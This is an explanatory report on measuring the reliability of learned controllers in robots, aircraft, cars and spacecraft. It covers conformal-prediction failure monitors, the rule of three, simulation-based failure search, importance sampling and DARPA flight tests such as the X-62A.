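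Forecasts have an advantage over the other scores because unfamiliar conditions are often harmless. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) show this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the changes produced movements very unlike those in training, yet the controller kept the pole upright.

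In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) train a detector on TaxiNet's failures. They compute which starting positions lead the aircraft off the runway and collect the images its camera would capture there. They report that the resulting classifier outperformed detectors based on prediction error or uncertainty. But the classifier is also a learned component, and its training images cover only morning, evening and night under clear or overcast skies.

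A monitor could also check the specific assumptions behind a safety argument, such as that the centreline is visible. Ruchkin plans to develop methods to find such assumptions, check them during operation and recover when they fail. An NSF award, *CAREER*, funds this work until 2030.

### Choosing the threshold with conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction sets the threshold from data, and its guarantee holds for any network and any score:

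1. Collect $n$ examples from familiar conditions that played no part in training, and compute their scores. These are the calibration scores.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, which here is the rate of false alarms.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. Raise an alarm when a new score is above the threshold.

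For $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The guarantee is

$$P\big(s_{\text{new}} \le s_{(k)}\big) \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

It assumes that the old and new scores are exchangeable, which means they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

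The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With only 99 examples, the actual rate for a particular threshold can easily be 3% or 7%. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples, because with fewer, the formula puts the threshold beyond the largest score.

More importantly, this guarantee doesn't limit missed failures. A detector that scored images at random would satisfy it and catch only about 5% of the dangerous ones. To limit misses, Sinha and colleagues calibrate on failures instead. They record the score at the first moment in each run when the network's error exceeds a set limit. If $A$ runs contain such a failure, the chance of missing a new one is at most

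$$\delta + \frac{1}{A+1} + D ,$$

where $\delta$ is the chosen risk and $D$ measures how much failures in use differ from those in the calibration runs. With 19 recorded failures, the middle term is 5%. The last term is zero if the conditions and the way the aircraft operates stay the same, but nobody can calculate it in advance for conditions that nobody has recorded.

### How time and changed conditions break the guarantee

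Images from a moving camera are not exchangeable. If an engineer takes 99 calibration images during 10 seconds of taxiing, they all show nearly the same scene, so they contain little information about the next day's run. One repair, used by Sinha and colleagues, is to treat each run as a single example by taking one moment from it. This restores the guarantee for new runs in the same mix of conditions, but an engineer needs 99 runs instead of 99 images.

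A change in conditions is harder to repair. Rain may push most scores above the threshold, and the detector should raise an alarm if the rain is dangerous. But harmless changes, such as fresh paint on the runway, might do the same, and the false-alarm rate could then be far above 5%. Robust conformal prediction allows for a shift up to a size fixed in advance. In every setting that Lin and colleagues tested, the estimated shift was larger than the method allowed.

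Their own monitor uses adaptive conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about the shift. It forecasts the safety margin, subtracts an allowance for error, and raises an alarm if the result is below zero. After each step it adjusts its working error rate:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t).$$

Here $\delta$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $e_t$ is 1 if the forecast was too optimistic by more than the allowance and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues used $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$. Each error lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the monitor more cautious, and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one forecast in ten is wrong. With these settings, the average error rate after $T$ steps is at most $0.1 + 21/T$, which is 11% after 2,100 steps.

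The guarantee covers the average error rate, so errors may still occur in a row. A long calm stretch also makes the monitor less conservative just before trouble starts. Lin and colleagues tested it on a small simulated racing car that steered using 21 laser distance beams. With five beams missing, the guarantee held, but the monitor predicted only 56% of the safety violations, no more than ordinary conformal prediction.

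They then trained an extra forecaster on the stretches the first one had predicted badly. The monitor now predicted 94% of violations, on average 4.75 steps ahead out of a possible 5, and 76% of its alarms were correct. This repair needs data from the changed conditions, so it would not help the first time the beams failed. The monitor also needs error-free information about the car's position and the obstacles, which a machine with a failing sensor may not have.

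### False alarms and missed failures

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can be too high for a system that checks many times a second. Ten checks a second make 36,000 an hour, so a rate of 0.1% gives 36 false alarms an hour. If a dangerous failure occurs once in 100 hours, there are 3,600 false alarms for each dangerous failure. Reducing false alarms to one in 100 hours would require a rate of about 1 in 3.6 million checks, and a conformal threshold for that rate would need about 3.6 million calibration examples.

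*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when an image activates a combination of the network's units that did not occur in training. On familiar traffic signs, it raised an alarm for 4.58% of images, and the network had misclassified the sign in 54.54% of those cases. At ten images a second, the monitor would raise about 1,650 alarms an hour, about 750 of them false because the network had classified the sign correctly.

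Waiting for several suspicious images in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. If each image had a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged and errors were independent, three wrong flags in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours. But if each wrong flag has a 50% chance of being followed by another, three in a row would occur about nine times an hour. Waiting for two more images also takes 0.2 seconds, during which the taxiing aircraft rolls a metre.

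Cai and Koutsoukos combine the evidence more flexibly. For each image they compute a p-value, the share $p$ of calibration scores at least as high as the image's own score. They multiply the factors $\epsilon p^{\epsilon - 1}$ across images and average the product over all $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, ten p-values of 0.01 give a product of almost 10 million, while ten p-values of 0.5 give about 0.03. The test can therefore respond to consistently low p-values without a strict rule about consecutive alarms.

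Choosing a threshold still means trading false alarms against missed failures. In the work by Sharifi and colleagues, an alarm can depend on the median forecast or on a pessimistic one that the true value should exceed only once in 200 times. The table shows the size of the trade-off for the best of their four forecasting models.

| Rule for the taxiing aircraft | Forecast used | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct |
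|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centreline | Median | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Distance from the centreline | Pessimistic | Almost 100% | 92.4% |
| Heading | Median | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Heading | Pessimistic | 93.2% | 30.8% |

For the distance rule, the pessimistic forecast cut missed violations from about 730 to 17 but raised false alarms from about 350 to 4,000. A smaller share of heading alarms was correct, partly because heading violations were much rarer in the test data (about 2,300, compared with nearly 50,000 for distance). On a real taxiway, where an aircraft should seldom break either rule, an even smaller share of alarms would probably be correct.

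How cautious the alarm threshold should be depends on what happens when the alarm goes off. A needless stop on a quiet taxiway causes a delay of a few minutes, so a cautious threshold makes sense there. It makes less sense for a car in a fast lane, where stopping is itself dangerous.

### Tests on braking and taxiing

According to Vardhan's *DARPA Assured Autonomy*, Vanderbilt University worked on detecting unfamiliar inputs for the Assured Autonomy program. Cai and Koutsoukos, also at Vanderbilt and funded by DARPA, tested their detectors on a simulated car that had to brake for a stopped vehicle about 100 metres ahead. The neural network that processed the car's camera images had been trained only in light rain. The rain became heavier than that in 92 of 200 runs, and the detectors detected the change in all 92, with an average delay of 0.6 to 1 second. At 27 metres per second, the car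 travels roughly 16 to 28 metres in that time.

Depending on the settings, they raised false alarms in none, one or two of the other 108 runs. This is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because each run lasts only about 7 seconds and all 108 amount to roughly 13 minutes of driving. Even a detector that averages ten false alarms an hour would have a fair chance of raising none in that time. The team also chose the alarm settings by search, which may make the results look better than they should if the search used the same runs.

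In another test, the researchers painted black lines on the simulated road to mislead a self-driving network. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, although the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36 runs, the alarms were correct because the images were strange, but the car did not crash.

The NASA-funded study by Sinha and colleagues is the most complete test on the taxiing aircraft because it includes the response to the alarm. An autoencoder checked for bad images, and an alarm made the aircraft brake to a stop. The team calibrated the detector on 100 runs in varied weather and tested it on 900 more. The share of missed failures stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even when the limit was 5%. With the limit at 10%, the aircraft always stayed within 6 metres of the centreline. More than 80% of the runs that the system stopped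 would otherwise have failed.

The detector needed far fewer examples than the 40,000 images used to train the network. However, the calibration and test runs came from the same mix of weather, so the people who set the threshold already had examples of the rain that was new to the camera network. The result supports doing a few trial runs before deployment in a new place, but it does not show that the detector would catch a kind of failure missing from those trials.

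### Failure detection for robots that follow instructions

Recent work applies these methods to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector to recognise failures in tasks new to the robot, using runs labelled only as successes or failures. The detector updates a failure score during the task, and conformal prediction sets the threshold for flagging a failure.

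A label for a whole run doesn't show when the failure began. For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers reviewed recordings frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task, for example by missing an object or getting stuck, so that they could measure whether an alarm came at the right time. The alarm threshold varies during the task, because a score that is normal while a robot reaches for a cup may be unusual once the robot should be holding it.

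*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor, Sentinel, that needs only successful runs and a description of the task, not examples of failure. Sentinel checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent, since a robot that keeps switching between two ways around an obstacle may hit it. This check misses a robot that consistently does the wrong thing, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing. That model is also a large learned component and can be wrong about an unfamiliar scene too.

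Calibration on successful runs does not solve the earlier problem. *FailureSpot* sets its threshold from tasks the detector has already seen, but a new task may have different normal scores, and then the conformal guarantee no longer applies. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this by training and calibrating the detector on deliberately altered versions of the robot's situations. This can prepare a detector for the kinds of change its designers thought to include.

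These detectors also flag failure at the task, which is different from danger. A robot that stands idle has failed but is probably harmless. A run may count as a success even if the robot knocks a person's arm while delivering a cup. To use such a detector for safety, engineers would have to label the calibration runs by harm or near misses, which are much rarer than task failures such as dropped cups.

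## How much testing is enough, and what can simulation contribute?

The rarer a failure is, the more trials it takes to show that it is rare. A few thousand trials can support a claim about failures that happen once in a thousand runs, but some safety targets for aircraft are a million times stricter. Engineers can run far more trials in simulation than at any test site, and they can use it to search for failures. The results still depend on how well the simulator imitates the world and on how often each situation really occurs.

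### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails in a fraction $p$ of its trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, testers run enough trials that a machine failing at exactly that rate would get through with at most a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

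The last step works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Passing means that a machine at the limit would rarely have passed, not that this machine has a 95% chance of being good enough.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Testing without a single failure | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| A robot succeeds at least 86% of the time | 20 trials | Perhaps an afternoon |
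| A car kills no more often than US drivers do (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |
| A system fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 34 years for 10,000 copies |

A robotics team that reports 20 successes in 20 trials has therefore not ruled out a failure rate of about one in seven. The road figures come from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. They assume a perfect test record, which even a good car would probably not achieve. A car half as deadly as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 96 deaths and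 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Road testing can feasibly support claims about more common events, such as injuries. Americans report 77 traffic injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to support a claim that an autonomous car injures people no more often than human drivers do. A company whose cars already carry passengers can collect miles much faster than a test fleet can, but this exposes the public to the risks of testing.

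In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used a stricter target than the billion hours in the table. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a 10-hour mission, or $10^{-10}$ per hour. At that rate, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

### What the count assumes

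The rule of three is only as good as its assumptions:

- The trials are independent. Twenty attempts to lift the same cup from the same table tell testers less than 20 attempts in different kitchens.
- The trials have the same mix of conditions as real use.
- Testers notice every failure.
- The chance of failure stays the same throughout, so nobody changes the software between trials.

Developers find the last condition the hardest to accept, because they test in order to find and fix faults, and strictly each fix resets the count to zero. Engineers have tried to keep some credit for earlier versions by modelling how reliability improves as bugs are fixed. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to published data on six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six, and on the fitted trend each fix cut it by a factor of about four. Even if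 that trend held, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Retraining a network is less predictable than fixing a bug, and the taxiing network got worse overall after its extra training on the runway crossing.

A researcher in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that the mileage figures leave out everything engineers know about a car except its test record. The researcher proposes asking how much driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had. Suppose they are 90% sure that a car is ten times safer than human drivers and see a 10% chance that it is ten times worse. After 27.5 million miles without a death, that 10% chance should fall to about 0.6%. If they had started with even odds, it would still be 5%. This approach needs far fewer miles, but the result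 depends heavily on the starting confidence, as the researcher concedes, and somebody has to justify that confidence with other evidence.

### Searching for failures

Simulation can provide many hours of testing quickly. If 10,000 computers each ran a simulation 1,000 times faster than real time, they would cover 3 billion hours in under two weeks. Simulators that generate camera images are usually much slower, and the 4,000 runs that Fremont and colleagues made with the taxiing network amount to only 33 hours of taxiing, so it helps to choose the runs well.

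The team from Boeing and the University of California, Berkeley used VerifAI for this. Engineers describe the possible situations in Scenic, a programming language for scenes. VerifAI picks a situation, X-Plane plays it out, and the software scores the run. Here it varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the weather and the time of day. For the 1.5-metre rule, the score works out as

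$$\rho = \min_t \big(1.5 - |p(t)|\big),$$

where $p(t)$ is now the distance from the line in metres at time $t$. A run that strays 1.2 metres scores 0.3, and one that strays 4 metres scores −2.5. A search can follow the score downwards from 0.3 to 0.1 to −0.5, whereas a plain pass or fail gives it no direction until the first failure.

VerifAI can pick situations at random, spread them evenly (Halton sampling) or use cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly shifts the probabilities towards the situations that went worst. After about 1,200 runs on one retrained network, cross-entropy sampling was choosing 79% of its starting points from the stretch 1,400 to 1,600 metres along the runway, which contains the troublesome crossing. Boeing had not told the Berkeley researchers which images it had trained the network on, so they could not aim their first searches at known gaps in the training data.

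They then trained new networks on the same number of images, chosen in different ways:

| Training images | Runs that met the 10-second requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original selection | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random, from the whole range of situations | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread over the same range | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

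Retraining cut the failure rate from about 45% to 14%, a rate that Fremont and colleagues call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. The last two networks left the runway about equally often, in 24 (0.6%) and 20 (0.5%) of 4,000 runs. The last one rarely left the runway at the crossing but still strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other retrained networks elsewhere. The training images came from the same range of simulated situations as the tests, so the gain may not carry over to other situations. Even 4,000 runs without a failure would show only that the network fails less than about once in 1,300 runs.

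Mathematical analysis can narrow the search for unsafe cases before simulation begins. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes how HRL Laboratories calculated where an AI system might behave unexpectedly, then simulated those cases to confirm that they were unsafe. For cars, NSF funds CRASH, the University of Virginia project on rare but realistic driving scenarios. The scenarios must be realistic because a simulated driver with no limits on its behavior can cause crashes that even the best car could not avoid, and those crashes don't help designers improve the car.

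### Adaptive stress testing

One way to keep a search realistic is to look for the most likely route to a failure. In adaptive stress testing, the software chooses a disturbance $x_t$ at each moment, such as a gust or a patch of noise in the image, and tries to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_t \log p(x_t) \quad \text{among runs that end in failure},$$

where $p(x_t)$ is now the probability of that disturbance. It learns by trial and error, earning more for likely disturbances and paying a large penalty if the machine survives. Suppose a taxiing aircraft leaves the runway after one flash of glare that occurs once in a million runs, or after three bad estimates in a row, each with a 1 in 50 chance. The three estimates have a joint probability of 1 in 125,000, so the method should settle on them. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* applied this idea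 to the miniature taxiing network, searching for likely sequences of image disturbances that made it fail.

The result is a single route to failure, which helps an engineer fix the system but doesn't give the failure rate. If thousands of other routes are almost as likely, the overall probability of failure is far higher than that of the most likely route.

### From failures found to a failure rate

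A search finds more failures than ordinary use would, so engineers can't simply count them. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in real use and $q(x)$ its probability in the tests. Each failure then counts with a weight of $p/q$:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\; \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} .$$

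The shares that Fremont and colleagues used to collect their extra training images make a convenient example. The failures in this table are invented.

| Start along the runway | Share in assumed use | Share in tests | Weight | Failures / runs | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–400 m | 20% | 35% | 0.57 | 14 / 350 | 8 |
| 400–1,200 m | 40% | 10% | 4 | 1 / 100 | 4 |
| 1,200–1,600 m | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 100 / 500 | 40 |
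| 1,600–2,000 m | 20% | 5% | 4 | 1 / 50 | 4 |

The raw count is 116 failures in 1,000 runs, but the weighted estimate is 5.6%.

The reduction in simulation runs is much greater for rare events. Suppose a combination of glare and worn paint occurs once in a million runs, and an aircraft fails in half the runs with that combination and in no others. Ordinary simulation would take about 192 million runs to produce 96 failures. If half the runs are set up to include the combination, about 400 are enough.

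The method gives an unreliable estimate if too few tests cover a place where failures happen. The cross-entropy search described above spent only about 1% of its runs on 70% of the runway. A failure there would carry a weight of about 70, over 500 times that of a failure near the crossing, so the result of a single run could change the whole estimate. If $q$ is zero for some dangerous situation, the estimate omits it.

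The estimate depends just as much on how often each condition is assumed to occur. For the runs in the table, it falls to 2% if aircraft never start near the crossing and rises to 11% if half of them do. Determining which figure is right for an airport requires records of how it operates, which the simulation can't provide. Fremont and colleagues made every daylight hour equally likely and had rain in a third of their runs, so their 9.1% is not the chance of an aircraft leaving a particular real runway.

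Simulation can test a system only under conditions the simulator can reproduce. X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%, so the team left out lighter rain. If drizzle on the lens causes the network to make errors, running more of these simulations would not reveal the problem.

### From AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

Flight tests expose what a simulator leaves out. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, begun in 2019, took learned controllers from simulation into a fighter jet. The programme started with the AlphaDogfight Trials, which explored whether AI agents, here meaning programs that fly an aircraft, could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). On 20 August 2020, an agent from the contractor Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Five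 wins out of five support only the claim that the agent would win at least 55% of fights against that pilot in that simulator.

The simulated fight was also simpler than a real one. Pope, Ide and colleagues, whose agent came second, describe a detailed model of how an F-16 flies in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). But the simulator gave each agent its opponent's position, speed and attitude with no sensor noise. An agent did damage just by keeping its opponent in a narrow cone 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of its own nose.

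Before their AI agents flew the X-62A, teams tested them in software simulation, then in simulation with aircraft hardware connected. DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft next but skipped that phase to save a year or more, according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022, agents from four developers flew the real jet against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons. Simulated opponents let teams test the controller on a real aircraft without risking a collision with a second one, and the flight plan in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* includes them for the same reason.

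DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. Shield AI, one of the developers, gives an example in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots found its agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot, and the company used their feedback in training.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the ACE teams made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the X-62A's safety trip system with letting a team update an agent and fly it again within hours. Such rapid updating is a very good way to develop a controller, but it makes the controller's reliability hard to measure. Twenty-one flawless flights by one fixed version would show a failure rate below about 13% per flight. The ACE flights cannot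 support even that limit, because the software changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres, then flew offensive ones and finally went nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, so a safety pilot would have had to step in well before the closest point. The safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. The Department of Defense had not said who won when DefenseScoop published *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), but the department did say that the team had developed ways to train and test agents for compliance with safety rules "in advance of formal verification methods".

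The X-62A flights left out some of the hardest parts of air combat. Air Force test pilot Gregory Search (2025) points out in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents or contested surroundings, where an enemy might jam GPS. The agent received its opponent's data directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors can produce megabits every second, with gaps and false alarms. The flights are good evidence that a learned controller can handle a real jet under supervision, but they provide little evidence about whether it could find and fight an enemy that is hiding from it.

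DARPA's successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is meant to address this. It covers combat beyond visual range, with several aircraft and incomplete information. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft has a conversion kit that leaves its core software unchanged, and the pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. In the planned next phase, AIR will use a group of these jets to test multiple agents in flight. DARPA gave no results on sensors or uncooperative opponents. The outgoing programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far to trust it.

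### Checking the simulator itself

Engineers validate a simulator by comparing it with recorded trials of the real machine. They start the simulation from the same position and conditions, run the same controller, and measure how far the simulated path diverges from the recorded one. Ideally they also test it on recordings they didn't use to tune it, because a simulator tuned to match ten flights will match those flights better than new ones.

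A simulator that matches reality in ordinary operation may not match it near a failure. A braking model might be accurate on a dry floor and badly wrong once the tyres slide, and few teams want to crash a machine to find out. Different parts of a simulator also need separate checks. X-Plane could predict an aircraft's motion perfectly and still draw shadows unlike those a wing camera records. The rule of three applies again when checking predictions of rare events. If a simulator predicts that 0.5% of runs leave the runway, it takes about 600 real runs in which the aircraft stays on the runway to show that the true rate is no higher.

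Developers can also train an agent to depend less on the simulator's exact details. In the Air Force-funded Have Remy project of 2025, test pilot students and Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles in simplified, randomised simulations and then flew them on the X-62A, as Aerospace America reports. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) quotes the company as saying that training took hours and billions of simulated missions. The project also tested software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. This checks the simulator directly, but the company's quoted statement gives no figures for the match.

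### Testing a spacecraft in stages

Spacecraft engineers can rarely repair a machine after a failed trial. As a result, autonomous software is too little tested for operators to trust it, and they trust it too little to allow more tests. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, propose adding one piece of reality at a time:

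| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Only the controller | Poor decisions, and failures that a search can find cheaply |
| Detailed simulation | Only the controller, with a vehicle model checked against spacecraft data | Effects of actuator limits and other subsystems |
| Processor in the loop | The flight computer | Timing and interface faults |
| Hardware in the loop | Control board, sensors and actuators | Faults in how the parts work together |
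| Robotic emulation | Robots or drones that copy the spacecraft's motion | Effects of real noise, and camera performance |
| Flight | Everything | Whether the earlier stages predicted correctly |

Every stage tests the software in a closed loop, where its decisions affect the data it receives next. Traditional spacecraft tests often play back recorded data instead, which shows that the software runs but not what effects its decisions would have.

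The team tried the method on a shoebox-sized satellite. A network trained by trial and error had to point a sensor at a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The network went through thousands of simple simulations, ten processor tests and eight hardware tests. The processor tests exposed an error in how the software calculated pointing commands and showed that the commands came too often for the spacecraft to settle between them. Eight successful tests would support a success rate of only about 69%, so the hardware stages are valuable for finding faults like these.

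In orbit, the network turned the sensor away from the target as the Sun came close and kept the required distance. The team then reran the ground tests from the satellite's actual starting state. The predicted attitude was usually within 5 degrees of the flight data, with the largest differences just after big turns. A separate monitor, trained on simulated runs, began forecasting the loss of pointing at about 900 seconds, about 350 seconds before it happened.

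This is encouraging evidence that staged tests can predict performance in flight when the problem suits them. Engineers can model the physics of turning a satellite quite precisely, and the network did not have to interpret camera images, so the team skipped the robotic stage. A taxiing aircraft or a household robot would be much harder to simulate. The proposal also covers only networks trained on the ground. Hobbs and colleagues expect that later spacecraft will receive periodic updates and may eventually learn in orbit, where there would be little chance to test a new version before it takes control.

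## How much reliability is lost between the laboratory and deployment?

The satellite behaved in orbit much as its ground tests had predicted. Most machines work in messier surroundings, and nobody has a general figure for how much reliability they lose in deployment, because few teams run the same tests on the same machine both there and in the laboratory. The available results vary widely. The reliability of one laboratory's robot hand fell by less than two percentage points when researchers put extra objects on the table. Waymo's driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers on city streets, but on one day in May 2026 seven of them drove into closed freeway lanes.

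### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison keeps the task, the measure of success and the amount of human help the same. The invented figures below, for a robot that fetches boxes, show how much difference human help makes.

| | Laboratory | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 200 | 200 |
| Finished, with or without help | 190 (95%) | 184 (92%) |
| Finished without help | 180 (90%) | 120 (60%) |
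| Hours of operation | 10 | 16 |
| Human interventions | 12 (1.2 an hour) | 80 (5 an hour) |

The robot's reliability falls by 3 points between the laboratory and the warehouse, to 92%, if human help is allowed, and by 30 points if it isn't. Its maker could truthfully advertise the 92% even though the warehouse pays someone to step in every 12 minutes.

Published demonstrations rarely allow a comparison between reliability in the laboratory and in deployment. If a robot succeeds 30% of the time, a team that films ten attempts has a 97% chance of recording at least one success. Someone usually returns the objects to their starting positions between attempts, whereas a robot in a real kitchen has to deal with the mess it has made. A remote operator may also be helping off camera, and the objects are often the ones the robot trained on.

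Research papers are more careful, but their tests are small. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that evaluations often use fewer than 15 runs, although camera angle, instruction wording, starting positions and table height all vary in practice. Five settings for each of these four factors would give 625 combinations, and 15 runs would cover 2.4% of them. The paper proposes software that picks the most informative combination to test next. To check that this beats random testing, the team made more than 700 real runs for each of three tasks.

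Even a comparison within one laboratory can be inconclusive when the samples are small. *HaWMPO* (2026) reports that a new training method raised a robot's successes from 15 to 17 out of 20 at putting a tissue in a box, and from 12 to 15 out of 20 at hanging headphones on a stand. Chance could easily produce five extra successes in 40 runs, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary. *X2Real* (2026) points out that comparing results across laboratories is harder because their hardware, surroundings and test procedures differ.

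*WLA$^3$* (2026) has a better design. Its tests use moved objects, different lighting or an unfamiliar tablecloth but keep the same instruction and definition of success, so any drop in performance has a known cause. The same approach would work for a move from the laboratory to a workplace, but it takes many more runs.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and one failure ruins the task. If the failures are independent, the chance of finishing is

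$$P = p^n .$$

| Success per step | Over 20 steps | Over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 97% | 54% | 5% |

A drop in reliability from 99% to 97% per step would look minor in a test of single grasps, and 20 runs would probably not reveal it. But it would leave a robot with little chance of completing a 100-step job. The loss between laboratory and deployment therefore depends on the length of the job as well as on the robot, and most of it can go unnoticed in a short laboratory task.

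If the robot in the middle row notices nine out of ten of its failures and can retry each of those steps once, its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. This assumes the second try is as likely to work as the first, which isn't true if, for example, the object is too slippery to hold.

Clustered failures also change the result. If all of a robot's failed steps happen on a few bad days, most of its jobs go perfectly, and the formula underestimates how often it finishes a job. A robot that fails a little every day can have the same average per-step reliability, so a buyer would also want to know how many whole jobs each robot finished.

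### DARPA's two robot challenges

DARPA ran two competitions that tested robots outside their builders' laboratories. In June 2015, 23 teams brought robots to the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in Pomona, California. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks based on a disaster site, such as driving a vehicle, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Only three teams completed all eight. Several robots fell over, although their teams had known about most of the tasks in advance and practised them.

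Remote operators guided these robots, so the scores reflect the combined performance of people and machines. DARPA did penalize human help at the scene, taking ten minutes from any team that had to go out and rescue its robot. It also deliberately interrupted the data link once a robot was indoors, so the robot had to work for short periods without its operator.

The Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021, required more autonomy. Teams sent groups of robots into an unfamiliar course in a Kentucky cavern to find and locate 40 objects in an hour, with one human supervisor per team. The two best teams each scored 23. Neither competition shows how much reliability the robots lost, because the teams had not tested them under the same rules in their own laboratories. But both show that good research robots were still far from dependable when someone else chose the place and time.

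### General-purpose robots

Newer robots use vision-language-action models, also called generalist policies. *RoboArena* (2025) compared several of them head to head on real robots at different sites. The models performed well despite new camera angles, lighting and backgrounds. They were more reliable at picking up, pushing and toppling objects than at using tools, handling cloth or following instructions that required more understanding.

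*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested that last weakness by giving several models tasks that need some common sense about objects, with no extra training for those tasks. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Success was below 20% when something hid or covered the target, and zero when the target was inside a container. These benchmark tasks were chosen to be difficult, so the results don't predict how often a robot would fail in a particular workplace. More worrying for safety, models with quite different designs mostly failed in the same ways, so using a second model to check the first may give little protection.

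There is less evidence from unfamiliar homes. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, designed its model π0.5 to work in homes outside its training data and tested it in some of them in 2025. The company scored how much of each task the robot completed, so a robot that put away four of five dishes every time would score 80% without ever finishing the task.

On another team's robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in only 22% of 40 attempts at arranging objects, according to *Foresight* (2026). On the same arm, SmolVLA, another general-purpose model, succeeded in 65%, and ACT, a design usually trained for one task at a time, succeeded in 50%. ACT's success rate fell to 8% on a Lego task that needed more precision. The 22% can't be treated as a loss from π0.5's results in homes, because the arm, the objects and the measure were all different.

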